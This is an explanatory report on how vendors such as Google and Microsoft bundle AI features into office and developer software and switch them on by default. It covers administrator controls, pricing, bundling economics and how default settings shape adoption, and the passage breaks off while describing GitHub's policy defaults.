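# AI features switched on by default in enterprise software: bundling, administrator control and procurement

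## What it means for an AI feature to be bundled and on by default

On 10 November 2026 Google began switching on two AI features in Gmail for adults with work or school accounts on Google Workspace, its office suite. One places a summary at the top of long email threads, and the other drafts or rewrites emails from a short prompt. Google (2026) announced that both would be on by default and that administrators and users could turn them off.

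Many vendors of office suites and developer tools now add AI summarising, drafting, search or task automation to subscriptions that organisations already hold, and they choose the default settings. By then the customer has usually signed the contract and finished its security and privacy checks, so it can be unclear who decided that staff would use AI on company email. The decision may have come from the vendor, the organisation that pays, the administrators who manage its settings, or the individual user, and quite often nobody on the customer's side made one.

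### Price and setting

The Gmail change combined bundling, which concerns price and contract, with default-on, which concerns a setting. People often confuse the two. A vendor bundles products when it sells them together at one price, so that the buyer cannot decline one and pay less. The alternative is an add-on, which the customer buys separately on top of a base subscription. A default-on, or opt-out, feature is active unless someone with authority turns it off. An opt-in feature stays inactive until someone with authority turns it on.

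An AI feature can be bundled or sold as an add-on, and either kind can be on or off by default. A company that disables Gemini, Google's AI assistant, in every inbox still pays the same bill. A company that declines an add-on avoids both the cost and the feature, but one that buys it may find parts of it already running.

| | On by default | Off by default |
|---|---|---|
| **Bundled** | Gmail summaries and drafting, in most of the world | The same Gmail features in the European Economic Area, Japan, Switzerland and the UK |
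| **Add-on** | Web search in Microsoft 365 Copilot | Copilot Cowork |

Gmail appears in both cells of the top row because its default depends on where the customer is based. The new features work only for people who have "smart features" on, a permission that lets Google use their mail and other content to personalise its products. That permission is off by default for customers based in the four places listed and on by default everywhere else. So a firm in Chicago gets the summaries unless someone opts out, but at a London firm on the same plan, someone has to opt in first.

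Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant for work data, sold per user. It can send queries to the Bing search engine to improve its answers, and an administrator can allow or forbid this. If the administrator leaves the setting unconfigured, Microsoft's default applies. Web search is on by default unless the customer has disabled a wider group of optional online features. For US government cloud customers, it is off by default.

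Copilot Cowork carries out tasks such as sending emails and scheduling meetings. Customers need the Copilot licence and also pay for each task, at one cent per credit if they pay as they go. According to Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork is now generally available* (2026), it is off until an administrator enables it. The per-task charge is probably part of the reason, since having it on by default would produce bills that nobody had approved.

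### From add-on to base plan

AI assistants in office software began as paid extras. Microsoft launched Copilot in March 2023 and still charges for it per user. Redmond (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot Implementation To Dos in Late 2026*, cites Microsoft's count of over 30 million paid licences, which he puts at about 6.75% of the Microsoft 365 installed base. Users without a paid licence can often use Copilot Chat, which Microsoft includes at no additional cost in many subscriptions, from the cheapest business plan to the largest enterprise one.

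Google sold Gemini for Workspace as an add-on until early 2025, when it withdrew the add-ons from sale, included the AI in all Business and Enterprise editions, and raised prices. In November 2026, it extended two of the Gmail features from particular editions to every Workspace customer.

Vendors still sell some AI features separately. Google offers newer add-ons such as AI Expanded Access and AI Ultra Access, and Microsoft bills Cowork by use. So far, vendors have tended to move drafting and summarising into the base plan and charge extra for more demanding work. A customer can therefore have both bundled features and add-ons from the same vendor, each with its own default setting.

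### The chain of control

Each customer of a cloud service has a tenant, a separate account and data area within the service. Each user in the tenant needs a licence, the right to use a given product. A licence alone does not make a feature usable. For example, an employee with a Copilot licence cannot run Cowork until an administrator enables billing for it.

The vendor has the widest powers. It decides which plans include the feature, its default setting in each region, and whether customers get a control for it. Google has given the Gmail features to every Workspace customer, but the switch that turns Gemini off in a single application comes only with its two upper Enterprise plans and some education products, so what a customer can refuse depends partly on what it has paid.

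Some organisations buy through a reseller or pay an outside provider to run their tenant. The reseller or provider cannot change the vendor's default, but it can hold administrator rights and act for the client. In that case, a new setting gets attention only if the provider routinely checks for changes. inforcer's *Copilot Cowork just went GA*, written for these providers, warns that having a feature off by default "only helps if someone is actually making the decision per tenant". There is little other evidence on how providers handle such settings, although a small business's provider may be the only one who ever opens the settings page.

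The buying organisation chooses the plan, signs the contract and writes its own rules on AI. It can decline an AI feature sold as an add-on, but if the feature is bundled, in practice it can only tell its administrators to turn it off.

Administrators control the tenant's settings, but not every administrator can change all of them. Only a "super administrator" can set Google's default for smart features, whereas an administrator with a narrower privilege can manage Gemini. Administrators can often apply a setting to a single department or group, so a legal team may work without a feature that the sales team has. The group normally doesn't make this choice itself.

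Users can generally restrict AI features further than their administrator requires, but they cannot restore what the administrator has removed. If an administrator turns off Anthropic's models in Microsoft's products, for instance, users can no longer choose them. Google's smart features are an exception. Administrators can set a default for everyone, but each user can then change it in either direction. Alamo (2026), in *Gmail Turned On AI for Your Whole Team. Decide Where It Stays*, calls this "a default, not a lock". The difference matters considerably to a company that wants a uniform rule on client email, because each employee makes the final choice.

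### What exactly is on

A default can determine whether an AI feature appears, what data it may read, which company's model processes that data, and whether it may take actions as well as answer questions. Vendors often provide separate controls for these, with different default settings, so an administrator who knows only that "the AI" is on lacks most of the information they need.

An icon in an application is the most visible sign that a feature is on by default, but the least informative, because it doesn't reliably show whether people can use the feature. Microsoft pins Copilot Chat to the navigation bar of its applications by default. An administrator who unpins it removes the icon from Outlook and Teams, but Microsoft notes that people can still open the service at its web address, and blocking it there takes a further step. Features can also be visible before people can use them.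 According to ChangePilot's *Microsoft 365 December 2026 Updates*, people with Copilot licences will see Cowork and similar metered features from the end of January 2027, but can't use them until an administrator enables billing. In the meantime, they can request access from inside the application.

Administrators control Gemini's access to data separately from its availability in each application. If an administrator turns Gemini off in Google Drive, a person working in Gmail can still ask Gemini about a Drive file. Google's *Control Workspace Intelligence for generative AI features* describes a different setting, which determines whether Gemini may search Gmail, Drive, Calendar and Chat for relevant material and is on by default for each source. Turning Drive off in that setting stops the searching, but Gemini can still read a Drive file that the user names or has open. Gemini draws only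 on content that the user already has permission to view, so what it can use depends heavily on how carefully the organisation has set those permissions.

The third object, the company behind the model, is invisible to most users. Microsoft's assistant, Copilot, runs on models from several firms, including Anthropic, the maker of Claude. Anthropic is a subprocessor, meaning another company that handles customer data on the vendor's behalf. Customers who wanted Claude in Copilot had to accept Anthropic's commercial terms until January 2026, when Microsoft replaced that arrangement with one under its own terms and data protection agreement. Microsoft could then turn the models on itself, because customers no longer had a separate contract to accept. It did so for most commercial tenants outside the European Union (EU), the European Free Trade Association (EFTA) and the UK. Directions on Microsoft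 (2026), an independent analyst firm, pointed out that the data then travelled from Microsoft's cloud to Anthropic's servers in Amazon or Google data centres, mostly in the United States, and that subprocessor status might not satisfy every company subject to EU data protection law.

Microsoft will switch on Claude models in Copilot by default in Europe on 9 December 2026. On 5 November, Lamanna (2026), in *Bringing Claude models in Microsoft Copilot into the EU Data Boundary*, announced that Microsoft would begin processing Claude requests from EU and EFTA customers within those territories by the end of the year, and said the setting was disabled by default there. Nine days later, Topedia Blog's *Anthropic models in Microsoft Copilot move into the EU Data Boundary* (2026) reported that Microsoft will now enable the models in every EU and EFTA tenant that has not recorded a choice. The models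 will stay off in tenants that have explicitly refused them. Constantin (2026), in *Claude goes on by default for UK Copilot users from 9 December*, reported the same change for the UK, which is outside the EU boundary. ChangePilot notes that Microsoft has announced no commitment to process UK requests locally. A separate set of Claude models stays off everywhere. Anthropic stores the data sent to those models, and Microsoft's customer agreement does not cover that storage.

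The last thing a default can switch on is the ability to act. Cowork can send email, decline meetings, post in Teams and reorganise files. According to Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork overview* (2026), the user approves each action before it happens, although Cowork can also start tasks on a schedule or when a message arrives. Its ability to operate a web browser has a separate switch, which was off by default at release, according to itelio's *(Updated) Copilot Cowork generally available today* (2026), a repost of Microsoft's notice to administrators. Mistakes are harder to correct here than in a summary, which a reader can ignore, because a sent email has already reached its recipient.

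Each of these needs its own agreement, because each raises a different risk and is usually a different person's responsibility. Whoever runs staff training may be content for an assistant to appear in Word, but the security team has to judge what the assistant can read, and the privacy officer has to know which companies receive the data and in which country. Someone else may have to answer for what the assistant does on the firm's behalf.

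Microsoft's December change shows how a vendor can extend an AI feature beyond what a customer originally allowed. Some tenants have allowed Claude only inside applications such as Excel and PowerPoint. Microsoft is retiring that option, and ChangePilot reports that these tenants will move to "All users" across Copilot. Some of them may not have chosen even the limited access, because Microsoft had turned on an applications-only setting by default for EU, EFTA and UK tenants created after 25 March 2026.

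### Preview and general availability

Vendors also release features in stages. In preview, customers try a feature early, often under special terms, and accept that it may change or disappear. General availability is the full release. Cowork spent three months in Frontier, Microsoft's preview programme, and reached general availability on 16 June 2026. Microsoft says more than half of the Fortune 500 were using it by then.

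A product can reach general availability before all its safeguards are ready. On the day Microsoft released Cowork, it still listed data loss prevention for the product as "coming soon". Data loss prevention policies let administrators stop marked or sensitive content from being processed or shared. Some features may also stay in preview after release, as browser use did. An organisation that reviewed Cowork during the trial would have had to review it again at release, when billing began and the set of models and plug-ins had changed. Microsoft tells administrators about such changes through numbered Message Center notices, such as MC1546435.

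### Kinds of evidence

Economic theory can explain why a seller gains from bundling or from a favourable default, but it cannot establish what a particular vendor intended. Vendor documentation is the best evidence of which controls exist and their default settings, but it goes out of date quickly. Lamanna's sentence about the European setting, for example, will have been accurate for under five weeks. Documentation also does not show whether a control works as described or whether administrators use it. Independent blogs help to track the changes, though firms such as ChangePilot sell tools for tracking them and benefit when each change looks urgent.

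Trials, usage figures and surveys provide evidence of what staff do once they have the software, whereas licence counts measure what employers bought. Incident reports can prove that a control failed on a given occasion, but they cannot be used to calculate a failure rate because failures that nobody noticed go unreported.

Procurement rules set out what buyers should check, and published assessments show what careful buyers found. Such assessments include data protection impact assessments, the documented reviews of privacy risks that EU and UK law requires before high-risk processing of personal data. The organisations that publish them tend to be large public bodies with specialist staff, so they are a poor guide to ordinary firms. Competition authorities can compel a vendor to hand over internal documents, which customers cannot do, but they investigate whether the vendor broke the law,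 and a default can be lawful even if the customer never chose it.

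## The economics: why vendors bundle AI and why the default setting decides

A vendor that includes AI in a subscription gives up the chance to sell it separately, and it pays to run the AI for people who never asked for it. Bundling can still be more profitable because customers value each product differently. The default setting matters because checking a feature takes staff time. An organisation will leave the vendor's setting in place if that time is worth more than what it could gain from the check.

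### Why one price can earn more than two

*Commodity Bundling and the Burden of Monopoly* (Adams and Yellen, 1976) gave the classic account of bundling as a pricing device. The model has one seller, two products, and buyers who want at most one of each. A buyer's value for a product is the most they would pay for it, and their value for the pair is the sum of the two. The seller must charge all buyers the same prices.

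Suppose a vendor sells an office suite and an AI assistant to two buyers, who value each product as follows, in dollars a month. The figures are invented.

| | Office suite | AI assistant | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Buyer A** | 14 | 2 | 16 |
| **Buyer B** | 10 | 6 | 16 |

If the vendor sells the products separately, its best price for the suite is $10. Both buyers pay that, which brings in $20, whereas only A would pay $14. The best price for the assistant is $6, which only B pays, because a price of $2 would attract both buyers but bring in only $4. The vendor earns $26 in total. If it sells only the pair, at $16, both buyers take it and the vendor earns $32.

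Of the extra $6, $2 is new value, because A now gets the assistant, which A values at $2 and went without under separate prices. The other $4 comes from A, who used to pay $10 for a suite A values at $14 and now pays the full value of both products. Schmalensee (1981), in *Commodity Bundling*, concluded that when buyers' values follow a bell curve, selling only the bundle apparently always leaves buyers worse off than separate prices.

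The result depends on which customer values the assistant more. If A does, so that A's values are $14 and $6 and B's are $10 and $2, the best price for the pair is now $12, which earns $24. Separate prices still earn $26. Bundling works best when the customers who care most about AI care less about the rest of the suite, but Schmalensee found that it can also be profitable when the two values are unrelated or positively but imperfectly correlated.

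A vendor can also sell the suite both alone and bundled with the assistant, which economists call mixed bundling. This becomes attractive once the assistant costs money to run. Say it costs $3 per buyer. The pure bundle then earns $32 less $6, or $26, and the vendor is spending $3 to give A something A values at $2. The vendor would earn more by offering the suite alone at just under $14 and the pair at $16. A would take the suite and B the pair, earning the vendor about $27, compared with $23 from separate prices.

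### Goods that cost almost nothing to copy

An office suite has hundreds of parts. Bakos and Brynjolfsson (1999), in *Bundling Information Goods*, extended the argument from two goods to very large bundles of goods such as online news or software, where an extra copy costs the seller almost nothing. People differ a lot in what they would pay for any single item, but much less in what they would pay for a large collection, because their likes and dislikes average out. The seller can then set one price that nearly everyone will accept.

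Suppose a vendor has 100 features, each worth between nothing and 40 cents to any given user, with every value equally likely. If the vendor sells them one at a time, its best price is 20 cents. Half the users buy each feature, so the vendor earns $10 per user. The whole collection is worth $20 to the average user, and few users value it at more than $2 above or below that. At a price of $18, about 96% of users buy the collection, and the vendor earns about $17 per user. Bakos and Brynjolfsson proved more generally that if copies are free and values are independent, the seller's profit per good rises towards its maximum as the bundle grows, and the surplus left to buyers shrinks towards zero.

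They also proved that a high enough cost per copy reverses the result. If values are spread evenly between zero and some maximum, bundling two goods stops paying once each copy costs about 14% of that maximum. For a very large bundle the threshold is 41%, but it falls to 0.41% if 99% of buyers place no value on each good. With a maximum value of $30, the limit drops from $12.30 per copy to 12 cents. AI features probably fall between these extremes, and nobody outside the vendors knows where.

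AI also breaks the assumption about copying, because each request consumes computing power. An assistant that nobody opens costs the vendor almost nothing, like an unused spreadsheet function. The vendor's cost therefore depends on how much people use the assistant, and a flat price gives them no reason to limit their use. Costs can also vary widely between users. Charles Lamanna, the Microsoft executive responsible for Copilot, told Axios in June 2026 that some users run hundreds of tasks a week and that "the costs can go very high", according to Miami Herald's *Microsoft changes Copilot pricing model*. A vendor with millions of users can predict its average cost well, but that doesn't reduce the cost.

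Bakos and Brynjolfsson caution that even when copies are free to make, the gains from bundling may disappear if the bundle contains something that some buyers would pay to avoid, such as advertising. A law firm that has to investigate and disable an AI feature in its email is in much the same position as those buyers.

### Google's 2025 price change

Before Google repriced Workspace in January 2025, the Business Standard plan cost $12 per user per month on an annual contract, and the Gemini add-on cost another $20, according to ITPro's *Google Workspace is getting a Gemini makeover*. Google replaced them with a single $14 plan that included Gemini.

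Let *s* be the share of users whose employer bought the add-on. Google received an average of 12 + 20*s* dollars per user under the old prices and receives 14 dollars under the new one. The two are equal when *s* is 10%, so the bundle brings in more revenue if fewer than one user in ten had the add-on.

The same 10% separates the customers whose bills rose from those whose bills fell. A company with 200 staff and no add-ons went from $2,400 a month to $2,800. A company of the same size that had bought Gemini for 40 people went from $3,200 to $2,800, and its other 160 employees got the assistant too. Google presented the change as making AI "accessible to every business". That is true of both companies, although the first could already have bought Gemini and did not.

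Profit also depends on the cost of serving the AI. Let *c* be the monthly cost of serving one active user, and *u* the share of all users who are active once everyone has the AI. If everyone with a paid add-on used it, the old arrangement earned 12 + *s*(20 − *c*) per user, and the new one earns 14 − *uc*. The values of *s*, *c* and *u* used here are illustrative, because Google has not published them. With *s* at 5% and *c* at $3, the old arrangement earns $12.85 per user. The bundle earns $13.10 if 30% of users are active and $12.50 if 50% are. The two arrangements earn the same when about 38% of users are active, and above that the bundle earns less.

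The next table gives the break-even share for other values. The bundle earns more when the active share is below the figure shown.

| Share who bought the add-on | Cost per active user: $1 | $3 | $6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2%** | Bundle always earns more | 55% | 29% |
| **5%** | Bundle always earns more | 38% | 22% |
| **8%** | 48% | 21% | 15% |

The cost of serving a user matters more than anything else in the table. A vendor can afford to give the AI to almost everyone if that cost is $1, but at $6 it relies on most people not using it. This may be why summarising and drafting, which need one fairly short response from a model, moved into base plans first.

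The calculation assumes that no customer leaves because of the higher price and none joins because of the AI. In the 30% case, losing about 2% of users would eliminate the bundle's advantage. In the 50% case, gaining about 3% would make up for the loss. These figures exclude the cost of running the rest of the suite.

Forrester's *Google Workspace Plus Gemini* argues that vendors that include AI without a separate fee, such as Zoom, expect to earn the money back by winning and keeping customers. It argues that Google, with its small share of the market, should concentrate on winning them, but it calls moving a company's documents and macros out of Microsoft 365 "a monumental effort". That difficulty also makes it safer for an established vendor to assume that few customers will leave over $2.

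Timing also favoured the vendor. Google (2025) began rolling out the features to Business plans on 15 January and to Enterprise plans from 29 January. According to Google's pricing page, the price changed from 17 March for existing customers with more than ten licences, and no earlier than 7 July for smaller ones. Customers on annual contracts kept their old price until renewal but received the new features within weeks. At renewal they could accept the features at the new price or leave.

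### Limits and credits

A vendor that includes AI in a flat price can cut its costs without raising that price by limiting how much each person uses. In the earlier example, half of all users are active and the average active user costs $3 a month. That average could come from nine in ten active users costing $1 and one in ten costing $21. If the vendor caps the heavy users at $6 worth of use, the average falls to $1.50 and the bundle earns $13.25 instead of $12.50. The bundle now earns more than the add-on, and the cap doesn't affect the other 90% of active users.

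Vendors moved towards limiting the use of bundled AI during 2026. Google's limits depend on the plan. In the Gemini app, a Business Starter user can run five Deep Research reports a month, and a Business Standard user can run 20 a day. Microsoft put "fair use" limits on the included Copilot Chat, starting on 2 November for organisations with up to 2,000 seats and on 9 November for larger ones (Millward, 2026, *Microsoft Starts Limiting Copilot Chat Usage For Users Without Paid Licenses*). Microsoft does not publish the thresholds, which can change during the day, and administrators cannot see or adjust them.

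The limits also help Microsoft find buyers. In the two-buyer example, the vendor couldn't tell A from B, but a person who keeps hitting a limit has shown that they are B. The message that appears at the limit usually includes a button for requesting a paid licence, and in some organisations staff can buy one on the spot unless an administrator has turned that off. Microsoft shows its resellers which clients have users reaching the limits and describes those users as "showing real demand". A reseller may therefore know more than the client's own administrator about who in the company has reached the limits.

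People with paid licences have limits too. Under the pricing Microsoft announced in September, the monthly licence covers everyday work, including an automatic option that picks a model for each request, while long-running agents and the most capable models draw on Copilot Credits, as Cowork does (Asböck, 2026, *Updates to the Copilot Premium pricing model*). Interpreter, which translates speech in Teams meetings, already has a cap of 20 hours a month. By late November, users who reached the limit on a chosen model could switch to the automatic option or carry on with metered billing, according to Topedia Blog's *Copilot Premium users can keep using AI models after reaching their limit* (2026). The menu also lists models they cannot select.

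A light task, such as a weekly status update, uses up to 300 credits, or $3 at one cent each, according to Microsoft's guide in *Microsoft Enables Consumption Billing By Default For Copilot Business* (Millward, 2026). A medium task, such as a briefing document with a spreadsheet and slides, costs up to $7, and a heavy one costs more. Ten light tasks a month could therefore cost as much as the $30 Copilot licence that an employee must already have to run them. These costs help explain why Microsoft did not include this work in a flat price. Lamanna told AFP that "there's not one overarching user license that makes sense" (*Microsoft launches AI agent with pay-as-you-go pricing*, Dawn, 2026).

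GitHub, the Microsoft subsidiary that runs a large platform for software developers, had already called the earlier pricing for its coding assistant, GitHub Copilot, "no longer sustainable" because coding sessions had become longer and more demanding, according to TechInformed's *Microsoft adds metered AI billing alongside software seats*. Directions on Microsoft (2026) reported that GitHub would keep its plan prices, at $19 per user for Business and $39 for Enterprise, but include a monthly allotment of credits in each, so the same price would now buy a limited amount of work.

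Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, expects the industry to settle on "subscriptions with some limits of usage plus a meter" (quoted in Foley, 2026, *M365 E7 to Launch May 1 for $99 Per User Per Month*). Nicole Herskowitz, another Microsoft executive, gave partners a reasonable argument against metering every task, which is that companies may respond by limiting AI to only some people. A flat price avoids that, but leaves the organisation with no running record, in money, of what staff are doing with the AI.

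### Microsoft's prices in late 2026

Microsoft sells AI to organisations in all the ways described so far: included, as an add-on, in a larger bundle and by the credit. These are its US list prices per user per month on annual terms.

| Product | Price | Paid Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Office 365 E1, E3, E5 | $10, $26, $41 | Separate purchase |
| Microsoft 365 E3 | $39 | Separate purchase |
| Microsoft 365 E5 | $60 | Separate purchase |
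| Microsoft 365 E7 | $99 | Included |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot add-on | $30 | n/a |
| Copilot Business add-on | $21 | n/a |
| Business Basic, Standard, Premium with Copilot Business | $28, $35, $43 | Included |

E3, E5 and E7 are successively larger packages for big organisations. E7, which Microsoft launched in May 2026, combines E5 and Copilot with two sets of tools for managing identities and AI agents. SAMexpert's *Microsoft 365 E7 licensing guide* puts the total price of the parts at $117 if bought separately. E5 and Copilot alone would cost $90, so a company that wants only those two can pay $9 more for E7 and also get tools with list prices totalling $27. This is mixed bundling much as Adams and Yellen described it. It suits a vendor whose AI is expensive to run, because customers who don't want Copilot can stay on E5.

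Customers cannot avoid paying for AI altogether. On 1 July 2026 Microsoft raised the monthly price per user of E3 from $36 to $39 and of E5 from $57 to $60. In *Microsoft to increase Office suite prices across the board starting July 2026*, Foley (2025) reported that officials attributed the increases to Copilot Chat and other AI, together with new security and management tools. Microsoft (2025) did not say how much of the $3 was for which, and the split can't be inferred from prices because no cheaper version of these suites comes without Copilot Chat. If about 6.75% of users have paid Copilot licences, as Redmond estimated, then at $30 each those licences bring in roughly $2 a month averaged across all users. The $3 increase is large by comparison, although discounts reduce both figures.

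Small businesses get different terms. *Act Now*, a post on Microsoft's Copilot blog (bryallen, 2026), lists prices for Copilot Business, which is limited to 300 seats. Subtracting the $21 for Copilot from the three bundle prices leaves $7, $14 and $22 for the suites, exactly what Google charges for its three Business plans with Gemini included. A small firm can therefore choose Google's built-in assistant or Microsoft's more limited Copilot Chat at the same price, or pay $21 more for the full Copilot. In practice it may pay less, because the post also advertised temporary prices of $18 for the add-on and $32 for the Premium bundle, and Millward was still reporting a range of $18 to $32 in October.

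### When the default decides

Whatever the customer pays, somebody has to choose the setting, and that takes staff time. Let *V* be the net value of a feature to the organisation over a year, meaning the value of the time it saves minus the cost of support, mistakes and risks to data. *V* can be negative. Let *k* be the cost of reviewing the feature and changing its setting.

If the feature is on by default, turning it off is worth −*V*, so the organisation does so only when *V* is below −*k*. If it is off by default, turning it on is worth *V*, so the organisation does so only when *V* is above *k*. When *V* is between −*k* and *k*, the organisation keeps whichever default the vendor chose.

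A hypothetical firm has 200 people, and its vendor adds email summaries. A proper review takes 40 hours of IT, security and legal staff time at $75 an hour, so the review cost, *k*, is $3,000.

| Net value of the feature | If the vendor's default is on | If the vendor's default is off |
|---|---|---|
| **+$5,000** | Stays on | Firm turns it on |
| **+$2,000** | Stays on | Stays off |
| **−$2,000** | Stays on | Stays off |
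| **−$5,000** | Firm turns it off | Stays off |

In the first and last rows, the firm gets what it wants whichever default the vendor chooses. In the middle two, it keeps the vendor's setting, which is rational because spending $3,000 to avoid a $2,000 loss would be a mistake. An untouched setting is therefore poor evidence that the customer likes the feature.

So far the most a firm can lose by accepting a default is $3,000, because it would act if more were at stake. That limit holds only if the firm knows *V* before it does the review, and usually it doesn't. Suppose the feature has an 80% chance of being worth $3,000 and a 20% chance of costing $10,000, perhaps because it exposes files that too many people have permission to open, and that the firm never changes a setting without a review. If the feature is on by default, a review helps only by catching the bad case, so its expected benefit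 is 20% of $10,000, or $2,000. That is less than the review costs, so the firm skips it, and one such firm in five loses $10,000. If the feature is off by default, the expected gain from a review is 80% of $3,000, or $2,400, which is also too little. Every firm in this position therefore keeps the vendor's default, including those with a lot at stake.

The size of the organisation also matters, because *V* grows with the number of staff while *k* grows much more slowly. A data-protection question takes about as long to answer for 50 people as for 500. If the value is $10 per person and the review costs $3,000, the default decides the outcome for any firm with fewer than 300 staff. The boundary is not sharp, because large organisations often face more expensive reviews, but defaults should have the most influence over small customers, who also have the fewest specialists.

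Frequent releases make the problem worse. Microsoft counted more than 1,100 new features in a year across Microsoft 365, Security, Copilot and SharePoint. Most need no review, but if one in 20 needed 40 hours, the work would take 2,200 hours a year, more than one full-time job. An organisation can lower *k* by writing a general rule, such as keeping every new AI feature off until someone asks for it. Such a rule only works if the vendor provides a control and gives notice before the feature arrives.

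The model uses one value of *V* for the whole organisation, but people within an organisation weigh different costs and benefits. Suppose the summaries save staff $6,000 worth of time, add $1,500 of work for the help desk, and carry an expected cost of $2,500 from mistakes and leaks. For the firm as a whole, *V* is $2,000, so the default decides. Staff notice the $6,000 benefit and would turn the feature on. An administrator responsible for the help desk and security sees a $4,000 loss and would turn it off. Both choices are reasonable, and the outcome depends on who controls the setting.

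While Gemini was an add-on, the person signing the contract had to decide whether it was worth $20 a month. Now that it comes with the plan, the buyer has no separate price to consider and little reason to revisit the question, even though somebody used to check the product as part of the purchase.

Vendors have reasons both for and against switching AI on by default. At a flat price, extra use raises their costs. If *c*, the monthly cost of serving an active user, is $3, raising the active share from 30% to 50% costs the vendor 60 cents per subscriber per month. The vendor would accept that only if the extra use led to renewals or upgrades, or helped justify a later price rise. Metered billing removes the conflict because the vendor charges for each extra task.

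Microsoft is now changing a default for a service where use does bring in money. Cowork normally stays off until an administrator sets up billing, but Microsoft planned to set it up itself for new purchases of Copilot Business. The change was due to start on 19 October 2026 for customers who buy directly, according to Microsoft's notice MC1476200, reproduced in DeltaPulse's *Simplifying AI access* (2026). Microsoft creates the billing account and applies a spending policy that covers current metered services and "future eligible services". A small firm that buys the licence therefore agrees to pay for features that Microsoft has not yet released, if its staff use them.

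The policy has a ceiling of 4,000 credits per user per month, about $40, which is almost twice the price of the licence (Millward, 2026, *Microsoft Delays Default Copilot Usage-Based Billing To Dec. 1, Adds Spending Cap*). A company with 100 users pays $2,100 a month for Copilot Business at list price and could owe up to $4,000 more. Customers pay only for the credits they use, and an administrator or reseller can set the ceiling to zero. Still, Copilot Business is for organisations with 300 seats or fewer, the customers least likely to review a setting.

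Resellers did review it, and they objected. Microsoft planned to extend the default to purchases through resellers on 2 November, then moved the date to 1 December, and has now postponed it to between January and March 2027. Millward (2026), in *Microsoft Delays Default Copilot Usage-Based Billing Again, Citing Partner Feedback*, quotes the company as saying "We heard your feedback". A reseller with hundreds of clients can use one review for all of them, so it may be worth the reseller's while to contest a change that is too small for any single client to contest. Customers who buy directly have no one to do this for them.

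### Bundling and rival products

Everything so far would hold even if the vendor had no competitors. A separate body of theory covers whether bundling can also drive competitors out. Chicago school economists doubted it. They argued that a buyer forced to take an unwanted second product will pay less for the first, so a monopolist can't collect its monopoly profit twice.

Michael Whinston, in *Tying, Foreclosure, and Exclusion* (1990), showed that this reasoning can fail when the second market has few firms and each needs a certain volume of sales to cover its fixed costs. For example, a vendor might sell a suite that every customer values at $12 and that costs nothing to supply, along with an AI assistant that costs $3 per user to run. An independent rival's assistant costs the same to run. If the vendor sells the two products separately, it has no reason to charge less than $3 for the assistant.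 Once it commits to selling them only as a pair, it also loses a suite sale whenever a customer chooses the rival's assistant. It would therefore rather sell the pair at any price above $3 than lose the customer. Because customers value the suite alone at $12, a price just above $3 is equivalent to giving them almost $9 to take the assistant. The rival loses sales, and it closes if its remaining sales no longer cover its fixed costs.

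A threat to bundle works only if the vendor is committed to it, because if the rival survives, the resulting price war hurts the vendor's own profits and the vendor would rather go back to separate prices. The threat therefore works best when bundling is hard to reverse. Removing an assistant from the design of every application takes much longer than changing a price list, which a vendor can do in a day.

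Barry Nalebuff showed in *Bundling as an Entry Barrier* (2004) that a vendor strong in two products can use bundling to protect itself from a newcomer with only one, without a price war. Suppose buyers value the suite and the assistant independently, with each value spread evenly between $0 and $10, and there are no running costs. The vendor earns $5 per potential buyer whether it sells the products at $5 each or the pair at $10. If they are sold separately, a newcomer with an equally good assistant can charge just under $5, sell to half the market and earn almost $2.50 per potential buyer. Against the bundle, it can attract only people who want an assistant but don't much want the suite. Its best price falls to $3.33 and its earnings to about $1.48, roughly 40% less. If the newcomer's fixed costs lie between those two earnings figures, bundling keeps it out without reducing the vendor's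 earnings.

Firms that train AI models have very large fixed costs, so this part of the theory fits them well. Bakos and Brynjolfsson (1998), in *Bundling and Competition on the Internet*, added a longer-term concern that single-product companies may have less incentive to create new markets if they expect a bundler to take most of the profit. Bundlers, though, may have more incentive to create those markets themselves. Anthropic is in a more complicated position because its models run inside Copilot and it also sells a competing assistant. Such a firm may lose assistant customers because of bundling but gain business as a supplier, which an independent maker of, say, a meeting-notes tool cannot expect.

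Defenders of bundling reply that customers usually benefit. Kobayashi (2005), in *Not Ready for Prime Time?*, surveyed the research and found that it consisted overwhelmingly of theoretical models. These models rest on restrictive assumptions about monopoly and rivalry and generally ignore the everyday reasons for offering a bundle. Crane and Wright went further, arguing that, on the best evidence they knew of, bundled discounts and tying harm consumers much less often than they help them. That evidence predates AI assistants, so it supports little more than a starting presumption.

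The benefits are at least easy to identify with office AI. The price of Workspace with Gemini fell from $32 to $14. A built-in assistant can follow permissions the organisation has already set, whereas a separate product needs its own connection to company data, accounts and contract. Forrester reported that people use AI more when it is inside the application they are working in than when they have to switch to another.

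Staff also get access sooner because nobody has to run a purchasing process, which is a gain when the feature is worth having. If 1,000 firms would each gain $2,000 from a feature but a review costs each of them $3,000, none has reason to review it, and having it off by default forgoes $2 million of value. But a security team would have spent some of the weeks saved examining the product, so the faster access is an efficiency in the bundling debate and a missing safeguard in the model of defaults.

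According to *Safe Harbors Quantity Discounts and Bundling*, a claim of exclusion requires harm to a rival, harm to consumers and a link between the two. Bundling can harm a rival while leaving a customer better off. For example, a customer might value an independent assistant at $25 a month and the suite vendor's own assistant at $10, when each costs $20. The customer buys the independent one and is $5 better off. The vendor then includes its assistant in the suite and raises the suite's price by $2 a month. The independent assistant now adds only $15 of value for its $20 price, so the customer cancels it and is $8 better off with the built-in one. The rival has lost a sale even though the customer values its product more, and the customer has gained $3 a month. A further $3 increase in the suite's price would erase that gain.

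## Microsoft and GitHub documentation: how features switch on after a notice

If reviewing a setting seems to take more effort than it is worth, an organisation keeps the vendor's default. A vendor that changes a default therefore changes the setting for all such customers at once. GitHub and Microsoft did this several times in 2026. They usually announced a change, waited between two weeks and a month, and then switched the feature on for every customer that had not recorded a choice. Refusing was not always simple, as customers that wanted one Microsoft setting off had to turn it on first.

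### GitHub's default for new models

A large company that uses GitHub Copilot has an enterprise account, which can contain several organisations, for example one per division. Administrators at both levels set policies, GitHub's term for the settings that control which models and features developers can use.

Until 2026, GitHub generally kept a feature off if administrators had not set its policy. In November 2025, GitHub (2025) corrected an error that had sometimes let organisations enable a feature whose policy the enterprise had not configured. From then on, the organisation's policy would default to disabled and stay "restricted unless the enterprise admin explicitly enables or delegates the policy". One exception was agent mode, in which Copilot works through a coding task in several steps. It was already on for everyone when GitHub first gave administrators a control for it, and GitHub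 (2025) set that control to enabled "to prevent disruption".

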